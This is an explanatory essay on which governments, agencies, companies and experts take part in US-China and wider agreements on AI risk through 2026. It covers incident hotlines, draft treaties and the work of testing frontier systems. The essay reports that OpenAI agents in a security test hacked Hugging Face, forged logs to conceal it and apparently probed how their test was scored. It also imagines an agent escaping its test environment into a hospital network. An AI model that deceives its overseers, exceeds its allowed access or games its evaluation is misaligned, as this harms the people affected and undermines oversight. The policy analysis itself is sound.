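# Who must take part in international agreements on AI risk: governments, companies and researchers

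## What a seat at the table means, and who has one now

In an international agreement on AI risk, governments try to limit the harm that advanced AI could do across borders. The harms that worry negotiators include cyberattacks by AI systems, military accidents, help for terrorists, and systems that escape their operators' control. An agreement may be a treaty with legal duties, a joint political statement, or a direct line for emergencies. The United States and China, whose companies build most of the world's strongest systems, had no AI treaty by early December 2026. They had a statement on nuclear weapons, a dialogue that had begun inside their trade talks, and a plan for an emergency line.

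Any international agreement on AI risk faces a practical difficulty because governments can sign it, but private firms build the systems and hold most of the knowledge about them. During the Cold War, the American and Soviet governments owned the missiles they agreed to limit. The leading frontier systems, which are AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, belong to the companies and laboratories that train them rather than to the American or Chinese government. These frontier developers include OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States and Moonshot AI in China.

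In July 2026, nearly 700 rogue agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) built on OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face and forged logs to hide what they had done, according to the Reuters report *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026). The account came from OpenAI and cybersecurity researchers. If the White House had wanted to warn Beijing about those agents, it would have depended largely on what OpenAI chose to tell it.

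### Five roles and four contributions

People who say that the laboratories, the Europeans or the scientists "must be at the table" may have quite different roles in mind. A party is a state or body that formally accepts an agreement's obligations. An observer may attend the meetings but has no vote and accepts no obligations. An adviser supplies a party with knowledge, sometimes from inside its delegation, and may influence the text considerably but has no obligations under it. A bound entity is a company that must obey the agreement through its own country's law, whether or not it helped to negotiate it. A verifier checks that the parties are complying with the agreement, as inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency do with nuclear material. One actor can hold two of these roles, as when a frontier developer advises on a rule that it must then obey.

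Four things make a participant worth including. The first is control over the risky activity, meaning the ability to halt a training run, hold back a release or switch off a data centre. The second is technical knowledge, which negotiators need to tell a rule that works from one that only sounds strict. The third is the power to enforce rules through laws, courts, export licences and inspectors. The fourth is acceptance by those affected. People who bear a risk that others create are more likely to accept a rule, and to help apply it, if someone speaking for them helped shape it. Negotiators can easily leave acceptance out because its absence tends to show only later, when states that had no say decline to cooperate.

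No candidate brings all four. The table lists the main candidates and the place each had in the official US-China talks by early December 2026, as far as the two governments and the press have reported.

| Candidate | What it mainly brings | Reported place in the talks |
|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese governments | Power to enforce | They negotiate, and would be the parties |
| US frontier developers | Control and technical knowledge | No formal role |
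| Chinese frontier developers | Control and technical knowledge | None |
| Chip-supplying states (Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands) | A means of enforcement, since they can withhold hardware | None |
| Other states | Acceptance by people who use the systems or suffer from their failures | None |
| UN bodies | Acceptance, through near-universal membership | None, though China wants the UN at the centre |
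| Public evaluators (state institutes that test frontier systems) | Technical knowledge, and a possible verifier | None by name |
| Independent scientists | Technical knowledge without a commercial stake | Unofficial and semi-official meetings only |

The first row makes the American government's control over its companies look somewhat stronger than it was in 2026. The government has the power to enforce rules on them but was mostly not using it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a May interview, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, that everything the leading companies had done with the government had been voluntary. According to Chen, the executive order that President Donald Trump signed in June set up a voluntary framework for cybersecurity reviews before release, and the government had not published the criteria. A promise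 from Washington about how American companies test their models would therefore depend, for now, on the companies' goodwill. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Chen that the Chinese side had expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough.

Taiwan's largest chipmaker, TSMC, makes the processors on which the leading American companies train their models, so almost any limit on AI hardware would involve it. Yet as Feifei Hung pointed out in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Taiwan's fate increasingly depends on bilateral negotiations in which it has no seat. In the same forum, Aidan Powers-Riggs put more weight on Taiwan's leverage, arguing that Washington and Beijing would risk global economic instability if either tried to settle the island's future without Taipei's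 cooperation. They can both be right, because Taiwan can have leverage over the chip supply without having a say in the rules.

Other governments have joined separate agreements with the United States or China. Four days before Trump and the Chinese president Xi Jinping met in November, the State Department announced a declaration on the security of AI supply chains. Nine countries signed it with the United States: the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (VOA, 2026). China objected to what its Foreign Ministry called closed, exclusive groupings. China had formed its own AI partnerships in July with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South (Asia Times, 2026).

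### Official and unofficial tracks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, Track 1.5 talks bring officials together with outside experts, and Track 2 talks involve only outside experts. Only Track 1 talks can commit a government to anything, but participants in the other two can try out an idea without their governments having to take responsibility for it.

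All three kinds of talks were under way in the late summer of 2026. Chen reported that Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI, had been sounding out Chinese counterparts on American proposals for the official talks. The former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd wrote that a Track 1.5 meeting he attended in Beijing in late August had discussed guardrails for AI. The officials met three weeks later. Companies had no formal seat at the official talks, though Mundie had informally helped prepare for them.

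### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, with support from technical ministries. The account in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, mentions no company or third country.

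The two governments published separate accounts of the meeting and produced no joint statement, project or set of rules. Washington called the exchange "candid and constructive" and said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI sector, including export controls on chips. The two governments also disagreed about who else should help make rules. China wanted the United Nations to play the central role, with standards based on broad consensus rather than the wishes of a few countries. The American side did not endorse this and spoke more loosely of building global consensus.

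The process produced its one concrete result six months later, when Xi and President Joe Biden met in Lima in November 2024. The White House announced that the two sides had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over decisions regarding the use of nuclear weapons." According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had confirmed the principle. The commitment is narrow, because it includes no means of verification (checks on whether the parties are keeping an agreement) and covers only two of the nine nuclear powers. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises a later proposal by Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University to extend the commitment to others, including Britain, France and Russia, and to work out more detailed controls under it.

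According to the same article, the two governments held no formal discussion of AI risk between the 2024 round and Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Geopolitechs describes the Trump administration as lukewarm about a safety dialogue and says the real bargaining over AI was about chips.

### Beijing, May 2026

The subject came back at least partly because of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong abilities in cyberattack and cyberdefence. Anthropic gave a limited group access to it in the spring of 2026. According to Lizzi Lee, writing in the DigiChina forum, Beijing at first treated Mythos as American hype or as a pretext for shutting out Chinese users. Later it began to worry that American firms would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure stayed exposed to them.

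Trump visited from 13 to 15 May. The two presidents led the talks, and leaders of large American companies joined part of the meeting, according to the White House readout quoted by Fox News (2026). On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson announced that the presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

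The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the same visit, dated 17 May, covers Boeing aircraft, soybeans, beef, poultry, rare earths, Iran and North Korea, but does not mention AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* also notes that Washington issued no statement to match the Chinese one. The omission fits a pattern that Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, found when comparing the two governments' readouts, in which the Americans publicized deals while the Chinese promoted a doctrine.

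American confirmation came in television interviews. Bessent described a protocol on best practices that would keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump was less sure of the idea. He told Fox News that the leaders had talked about guardrails, that it was hard to set them up while competing, and that "we want to have some guardrails." The Chinese announcement did not specify the scope of the talks, but before the summit the Chinese ambassador in Washington had spoken of a "race to the top" on safety, which suggests a wider agenda than Bessent's. Bessent thought talks might start within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to start.

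### New York and Washington, September 2026

In early September, the plan was for talks only about AI. Chen's sources expected Bessent to lead for the United States and Vice Premier He Lifeng, his usual counterpart, to lead for China, possibly with the top science officials of both governments attending. The Americans wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and to complain about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. One of their proposals was to ask American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information, which would have left much of the work to laboratories that were not part of the talks.

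Bessent and He discussed both AI and tariffs when they met in New York on Sunday 20 September with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) names these three but neither of the science officials, and it mentions AI in a single sentence at the end of a report on trade. The Chinese commerce ministry called the exchange the first dialogue on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade negotiators had therefore taken over a subject that security officials and diplomats handled in 2024.

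The main American proposal in New York was an incident channel, a direct line for the US and China to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the two sides had kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

It accepted within the week. Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and this time both governments put the AI outcomes in writing. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for advanced AI and does not imply a machine that surpasses humans in everything. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same two items and said the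 next round of the dialogue was due in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) noted that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs.

The American and Chinese accounts differ over the technology's name. EFE's *China y EEUU alcanzan acuerdo sobre carbón y establecen canal de diálogo* (2026) reported that, according to the White House text, the two countries had agreed to call it "superintelligence". Xinhua's *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that a Chinese spokesperson, asked about this, said China attaches importance to the American position and respects the American choice of term. That does not commit China to using the term, and Chinese statements have gone on using "AI". The word itself matters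 little, but if one government can announce an agreement on vocabulary that the other describes only as respecting its choice, one government's report of a weightier agreement also deserves some care.

The incident channel had a more serious gap. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what kind of notice each side would give. The presidents did not seem to agree on the purpose either. EFE reported that Trump said on social media that the technology should be left as it is, while Xi called at the meeting for keeping it under human control.

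### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 11 November Bessent described his aims for the third summit of the year, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he wanted the two sides to share methods for testing advanced systems and to create the direct alert channel. He still spoke of the channel as something to be created, and in mid-November VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the emergency mechanism was not yet operating and that communication had so far relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent and use remotely.

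Xi and Trump met on 19 November. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio flanked Trump at the start, and Russian President Vladimir Putin waited for a three-way meeting afterwards. The Chinese readout included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the American government had not yet published its account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared. Global Times (2026) carried the Chinese version, in which Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI always stays under human control.

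Trump made the larger claims the next day at a White House press conference, where he said of himself and Xi that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us." KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) attributed a softer version of the remark to Trump, that the two countries could work together on safeguards.

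Bessent made a more specific claim, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes." If so, this would be a large step beyond Lima, from nuclear weapons to warfare in general. But VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Bessent's wording also shifted during the interview. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, also quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." An armed drone that picks its own target in a border skirmish would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Without a text, outsiders can't tell which version Xi accepted, or whether he agreed to something closer to his own general phrase about human control.

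The leaders did put some things in writing that day. They and Putin issued a declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The contrast is only weak evidence, since that sentence dates from the Reagan years and is easy to repeat. But for now, the Lima statement and the two September items have much firmer support than anything officials have claimed for Shenzhen.

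Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, when the leaders of the G20 group of large economies gather in Miami. On 4 December, before that meeting, The Times of Israel's *Chinese-linked hackers said to be behind recent security breaches* (2026) relayed a New York Times report, based on accounts from American officials, that hackers tied to China had probably used an advanced AI hacking tool to break into several US government systems, including sensitive CIA and FBI networks. The September announcements left open whether such an intrusion would count as an "SI incident" and so call for a message through the channel.

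## The case for starting with Washington and Beijing, and which agencies they must send

Trade negotiators from Washington and Beijing took up AI because they were already meeting about tariffs. Nobody planned the talks as the first stage of a wider agreement, but many people who study AI risk would have started with the same two countries. Their reasons apply to an emergency hotline as well as to an outright ban.

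American and Chinese companies build most frontier systems, so a rule that both governments enforce would cover most of the activity that worries people. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States alone stopped advancing, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too, they think the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years.

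The size of the American lead is in dispute. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Trump told reporters in September that the lead was at least a year and perhaps a year and a half (CBS News), and he took it as a reason to share less with China. Even if he is right, an American pause without China would end the lead within a year or two.

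A small group can also change its rules faster. Suppose that every member of an agreement can veto a change, and that each would independently accept it 95% of the time. Two members would both accept it about 90% of the time, but twenty members would all accept it only about 36% of the time. The two-member figure is too high for the United States and China, because they are rivals and will probably refuse each other more often than Canada and Norway would. Still, speed matters more for AI than for most subjects of treaties, because developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computing power. A limit that looks strict when governments sign it may be too loose a few years later, and they must be able to tighten it.

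Other countries can join afterwards. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, published just before the May summit, Singer (2026) argues that the United States and China must lay the foundation for everyone else. Singer accepts that some precautions have to be global, such as better physical security at biological laboratories.

### A council of two

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff believe that developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, whereas the Trump administration uses it for advanced AI in general. Their draft treaty of November 2025 would stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to control it, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

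The draft limits the computing power used for training, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Governments would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so a training run of that size would be illegal. To enforce the limits, governments would trace existing AI chips and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 processors, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. They would also ban some research, because better algorithms could make up for the missing hardware.

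An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks. The Council could later admit other states with great power or particular leverage over AI development, which would seem to include a chip-supplying state such as the Netherlands. Scher and colleagues want as many countries as possible to join the coalition but only a few to sit on the Council, because a small group of governments can approve changes fastest. Other countries may be hard to persuade to join, since a handful of governments could rewrite their obligations.

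Starting with two rivals also helps with verification. Scher and colleagues assume that neither government will trust the other's word or an international inspector's, so the draft lets each use its own intelligence services to check on the other. Each would have the means to catch the other cheating, and more reason to look than members of a founding group of close allies would.

The argument is weakest on how other states would join. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to bring in nearly all of them by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by sanctioning those who hold out. This is a judgement about geopolitical influence rather than a finding. They acknowledge other drawbacks, including that the treaty would give up America's technological lead, could expose secrets to inspectors, and currently has no political backing.

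### Talks that ask for less

Most specialists on US-China relations don't expect an arms control treaty for AI soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called one "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future." Three think tanks have suggested what the two governments could do instead.

The most cautious proposal comes from Brookings. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that technical officials from the two countries should meet regularly to compare how they test for three dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and failures in critical infrastructure. The officials wouldn't negotiate, and neither government would make its own precautions depend on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander take this idea of "parallel"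 action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. They see the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as an example, since each president affirmed a policy he would have followed anyway. They would leave chip controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. Over time the meetings could grow into a network of specialised officials from many countries, still without any power to regulate.

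Singer, at Carnegie, would begin with testing methods alone. The United States and China could discuss how to organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault before release. They would not exchange the prompts that draw out sensitive information, or the specialist biological knowledge that testers feed into models. The American government would need help from frontier developers to know what it can share, although Singer warns that the companies have their own interests. Singer also rejects any trade of chips for safety promises.

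The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, asked for considerably more shortly before the September talks. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that the two governments begin discussing how to slow frontier development if it becomes too dangerous. It sets out five things to aim for:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent warnings;
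- a shared definition of a genuine security threat, as distinct from commercial competition;
- a working group with a date for its next meeting;
- a declaration that both sides should publish research on keeping AI under control;
- a joint statement by the two presidents on the risk of losing control.

Beyond the channel and another round of talks, the September summit brought no shared definition of a threat and no commitment to publish research.

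The Center for American Progress argues that such talks need self-interest, not trust. The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an AI system that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. The party probably believes it can manage its own laboratories, so it has more to fear from an American company that rushes out a model under pressure from investors. This is a guess about how Chinese leaders think, but it fits a commentary published before the talks, in which the state broadcaster CCTV insisted that Washington first show that any rules bind American companies.

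Bessent dismissed a pause on 8 September, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He may well be right, but he was predicting China's behaviour, and he could hardly test that prediction without asking the Chinese.

### Talking in order to delay

Critics of the talks say Beijing has good reasons to keep them going and let them produce nothing. While officials discuss what a dangerous capability is, Chinese companies can keep copying American models and publishing their own. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat and a fellow at the research organisation GovAI, took this objection seriously in a September 2026 article in ChinaTalk. Drawn-out negotiations preserve the status quo, which in some areas is almost certainly what China wants. Kimmel added that American officials may also want to talk and do nothing, because a dialogue looks good on a list of summit results and can hold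 off binding rules.

The critics can point to the agreement Washington and Beijing made when Xi visited the United States in 2015. Each government promised not to conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking if the intent was to give its companies a commercial advantage. Kimmel describes the agreement as short-lived and unenforceable. Whether a theft broke the agreement depended on intent, and neither government trusted the other's account of what its hackers had intended.

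In 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China suspended climate talks and several military and law-enforcement dialogues with the United States. In 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, a line set up for crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

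Kimmel concedes most of this and still thinks the talks are worth having. Disputes over export controls can stay in the economic channels that already handle them. The two governments will never agree on censorship, so Washington should prepare its own countermeasures. That leaves the talks to address dangers neither government wants, such as a terrorist group using a model to design a pathogen.

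Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six people from Track 2 dialogues or AI safety work to rate twelve topics for value and feasibility, to see which ones the two countries might still discuss in a year when relations are bad. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to find and fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined the value and feasibility ratings, the top topics were weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors and nuclear risk. The survey is limited evidence because it covered only thirteen people, drawn mostly from one person's contacts. But the former officials had negotiated with Chinese officials, so their pessimism should lower expectations somewhat.

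The strength of the objection depends on what Washington holds back while it talks. If American officials delayed new chip restrictions to keep a dialogue alive, Beijing would gain from every extra month. MacCarthy and Schonander propose an exchange in which American officials would delay nothing, so China would gain little by stalling. The Commerce Department tightened chip access two days before the Shenzhen summit opened, which suggests that the talks were not restraining it much.

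The two failures also need different remedies. In 2015 the governments needed a rule whose breach an outsider could recognise without knowing anyone's intent. A cap on computing power comes closer to that than a promise about intent does. In 2023 the equipment was in place, but the people at the Chinese end chose not to use it. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for "a habit of talking" before an emergency. Officials who exchange routine messages every week may find it easier to answer an alarming one, though the habit would not have helped if they had been ordered to stay silent.

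### Which part of each government

A delegation can speak for its country without including anyone who has tested a frontier system. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published in July 2026, calls this problem the expertise-authority gap. In both the United States and China, the people with the power to decide are not the ones with the skill to evaluate models. Asia Society still treats distrust and rivalry as fundamental, but claims that even when the two presidents want to cooperate, little will follow unless agencies exist that can carry out what they agreed.

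It divides the work of governing frontier systems into five functions: testing what a model can do, judging what those abilities mean for national security, weighing the effects on industry, dealing with the other government through diplomats, and getting the result approved by someone close to the top of government. The table shows roughly who does what.

| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
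| Technical evaluation | CAISI; the Energy Department's nuclear laboratories | Several technical institutes, none with a clear mandate |
| National-security review | NSA, other cyber and intelligence agencies | Ministries of state security and public security, the military |
| Effects on industry | Commerce Department | Planning commission (NDRC), industry ministry (MIIT) |
| Diplomatic coordination | State Department, and Treasury through the trade talks | Foreign ministry, and the commerce ministry on trade |
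| Political authorisation | The president | Xi, advised by senior party leaders |

In Washington, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, has the most experience testing frontier systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI let it evaluate their models, but only by voluntary agreement, and it cannot stop a release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, administration officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations for now.

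The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign networks and protects American ones, has far more influence. Trump's June executive order put security agencies in charge of a classified test of models' hacking abilities and encouraged companies to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. But Asia Society doubts that an intelligence agency belongs in the opening rounds of a dialogue with China. Chinese officials would reasonably wonder whether an NSA official asking about their models' weaknesses meant to exploit them.

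Some of the Energy Department's expertise might be easier to share. Since April 2024, its National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Neither government wants a third party to learn how to build one, so Asia Society thinks weapons of mass destruction may be the easiest subject for technical exchange. Cybersecurity is harder, given American complaints about Chinese hacking.

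The Treasury matters because Trump put its secretary, Scott Bessent, in charge of the trade negotiations that led to the AI dialogue. But the department has little history with AI, and Bessent has a small staff.

In June, one part of the American government showed that it could stop a model, even though the main system of review is voluntary. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, the government used export-control law to restrict foreign access to it. As MacCarthy and Schonander recount, Anthropic then withdrew the model from public use, and the government later lifted the restriction on Fable. The powers it used were designed for exports, and CAISI, which knows most about models, does not hold them.

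China has more rules for AI than the United States, but most of them don't address the dangers of frontier systems. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) requires security assessments from companies that offer large language models, and it polices online speech. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy and technical standards. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning body, has gained influence over AI, but it concentrates on data centres and investment. None of these agencies specialises in judging how dangerous frontier systems are. China's research institutes have some of that expertise, though the network that links them does not test models itself.

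The foreign ministry represents China in AI diplomacy, but according to Asia Society, it lacks the rank, budget and technical knowledge to direct the CAC, the planners or the security services. The security ministries and the military can limit what China can offer, even though they may never meet an American negotiator. Diplomats also have no route for reporting a useful meeting that compares with the CAC's route for reporting AI threats. Reports that pass through the CAC probably reach the top quickly, because Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits above it in the party hierarchy.

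Asia Society uses the gap to explain why the Geneva channel of 2024 did not outlast the Biden administration. It argues that the channel depended mainly on generalists from the White House and the diplomatic services, and that no agency with both technical skill and authority over frontier systems had a stake in keeping it going. MacCarthy and Schonander, however, write that the American team consisted of technical experts under two senior officials, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and that the conversation drifted into trade. Singer gives much the same account and adds that the Chinese side wanted to discuss lifting export controls.

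Both accounts may be partly true, since the Americans could have brought experts to Geneva without giving any technical agency the job of continuing the talks. But Asia Society's explanation is probably overstated, because a new president took office with little interest in a safety dialogue, and he could have dropped a well-staffed channel too. With permanent staff, the Americans would at least have had people who knew their Chinese counterparts when interest returned in 2026.

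Each government should therefore send at least senior officials and experts, the pairing MacCarthy and Schonander recommend. On the American side, that would mean Bessent and CAISI, joined by the nuclear laboratories when weapons are the subject. China would need to send someone from the CAC or the public security ministry alongside its trade officials, plus an institute with official authority to evaluate models. The institute may be the hardest to arrange, since Beijing would first have to choose one.

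### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the US government's dealings with AI companies and other groups, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The other members he named were the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the head of the federal personnel office, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). The Force reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, as Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* reported, and has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the recommendations are due around the start of February 2027.

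This closes some of the gap, because Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies and can get a decision from the president, which no one at CAISI could do. But none of the members Trump named comes from CAISI, the Energy Department, the Treasury or the State Department. Bessent still described the results of the Shenzhen summit in November, so one official coordinated AI policy at home while another discussed it with China. On paper, the reform strengthened the side that already had authority, though the two officials may work together well, and the Force could bring in CAISI's staff without giving the centre a seat.

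The Super Intelligence Force could matter more for incidents. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), it is expected to examine how companies and agencies report AI-related breaches and hacks, and what the government could do better under its existing powers. The line to Beijing will be of little use unless this reporting improves.

### A warning about a hospital

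Suppose an American company is testing a group of AI agents, and one of them escapes its test environment and enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu. While searching for something that would help with its task, it locks the staff out of patient records, though nobody ordered an attack. Chan used a similar example, an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital, when he told VOA what the new channel would probably be for.

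Nobody can send a warning until the company notices what its agent has done. In July, that took OpenAI about a week. According to its technical report of August 2026 and press coverage, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal, which resembles the Chengdu case even more closely.

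The hospital would know about the attack much sooner than that, because its screens would be locked. It would probably tell the Chinese authorities, who might trace the attack to the United States before the American company had looked at its own records. The first message across the channel could then be an accusation from Beijing, and the American official who received it would know nothing about the attack.

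Once the company knows, it has to tell someone in Washington. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would need domestic systems requiring the big AI companies to report serious incidents before a channel could work. The United States has no broad federal AI law. California and some other states have passed AI laws, but a state agency can't contact Beijing on the country's behalf. In October Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a crisis line to China, along with federal safety standards and the reporting of serious failures, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*. Without a federal reporting requirement, a company worried about lawsuits or its share price could keep an incident from Washington, which then couldn't warn Beijing.

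If the company did report the break-in and the report reached CAISI, its staff could question the company's engineers and work out whether the agent was still active. But they couldn't authorise a message to a foreign government. Clayton or Bessent could get that authority, but they might not be able to explain what had happened without CAISI's help, and an intelligence official might hesitate to reveal how a secret American model had got past the hospital's defences.

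The two governments also haven't agreed on what counts as an incident. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) compares the channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, when both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. An official deciding about the hospital would have no such shared understanding.

An AI hotline also needs someone in China to answer it. Before the Shenzhen summit, Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked who would sit at each end of the line, and no one had said publicly. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* finds the existing hotlines deficient in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience, and recommends a dedicated line to technically capable counterparts. Delay could be fatal in a case like the one imagined in an early proposal for an AI hotline, published by Lawfare, in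 which an advanced system tries to get into critical infrastructure and the two countries have only minutes to react.

The person who answers the call also needs to be able to help the hospital. A trade official or diplomat would have to persuade the public security ministry, which supervises network security, or the emergency response centre that works with the CAC, to help. The explanation he gave them would probably sound strange. METR, an American group that tests AI systems, concluded in August that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored. Chinese security officers who had just found an American program inside a hospital might think a similar explanation was a cover story.

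They would be more likely to accept it from an engineer who could show them the agent's records. The Center for American Progress recommended opening the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face case, with time for Chinese questions, which would have given both sides some practice. Only the American company could shut down the agent at its source, so it would have to stay in contact with the officials until the attack was over, even though it has no seat in the talks.

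If the agent ran on a Chinese open-weight model and the hospital were in Ohio, there might be no warning. Anyone with enough hardware can download such a model, change it and run it without the developer's knowledge. Moonshot AI might first hear about the attack from the news, and until then Chinese officials would have nothing from the company to pass on.

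## The case for an agreement among allies before China joins

Safety tests can produce dangerous information. If a model gives testers correct instructions for making a pathogen more contagious, their report has to explain, at least roughly, how they got the instructions. Britain might send such a report to Australia but would hesitate to send it to China. This is one reason some people would rather start with an agreement among allies.

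Supporters of starting with allies expect friendly states to agree on common rules faster, since they don't have to write each rule on the assumption that a partner will cheat. The United States and its partners also control most of the supply of advanced chips. A coalition with working rules and chips to offer might therefore win more concessions from Beijing than Washington could alone.

Such a coalition would work like a club. To join, a government might have to test frontier systems before release and stop anyone from reselling chips to outsiders. In return it would get test results, early access to strong models for defending its networks, and chips without a long wait for an export licence. China could join later on the same terms, and it would lose more by staying out as the club grew. Chips give the club most of its leverage, because the supply chain runs through only a few countries.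 If one country refuses to sell, Chinese buyers can try the others, but they may have no other supplier once all of them refuse.

Anthropic has already run something like this for its own model, Mythos. MacCarthy and Schonander describe how the company's Project Glasswing helped selected organisations protect their systems against the kind of attack that Mythos had made possible. The project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has called for both chip limits and cooperation with China, turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos.

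### Exclusion, a later invitation, or rivalry with talks

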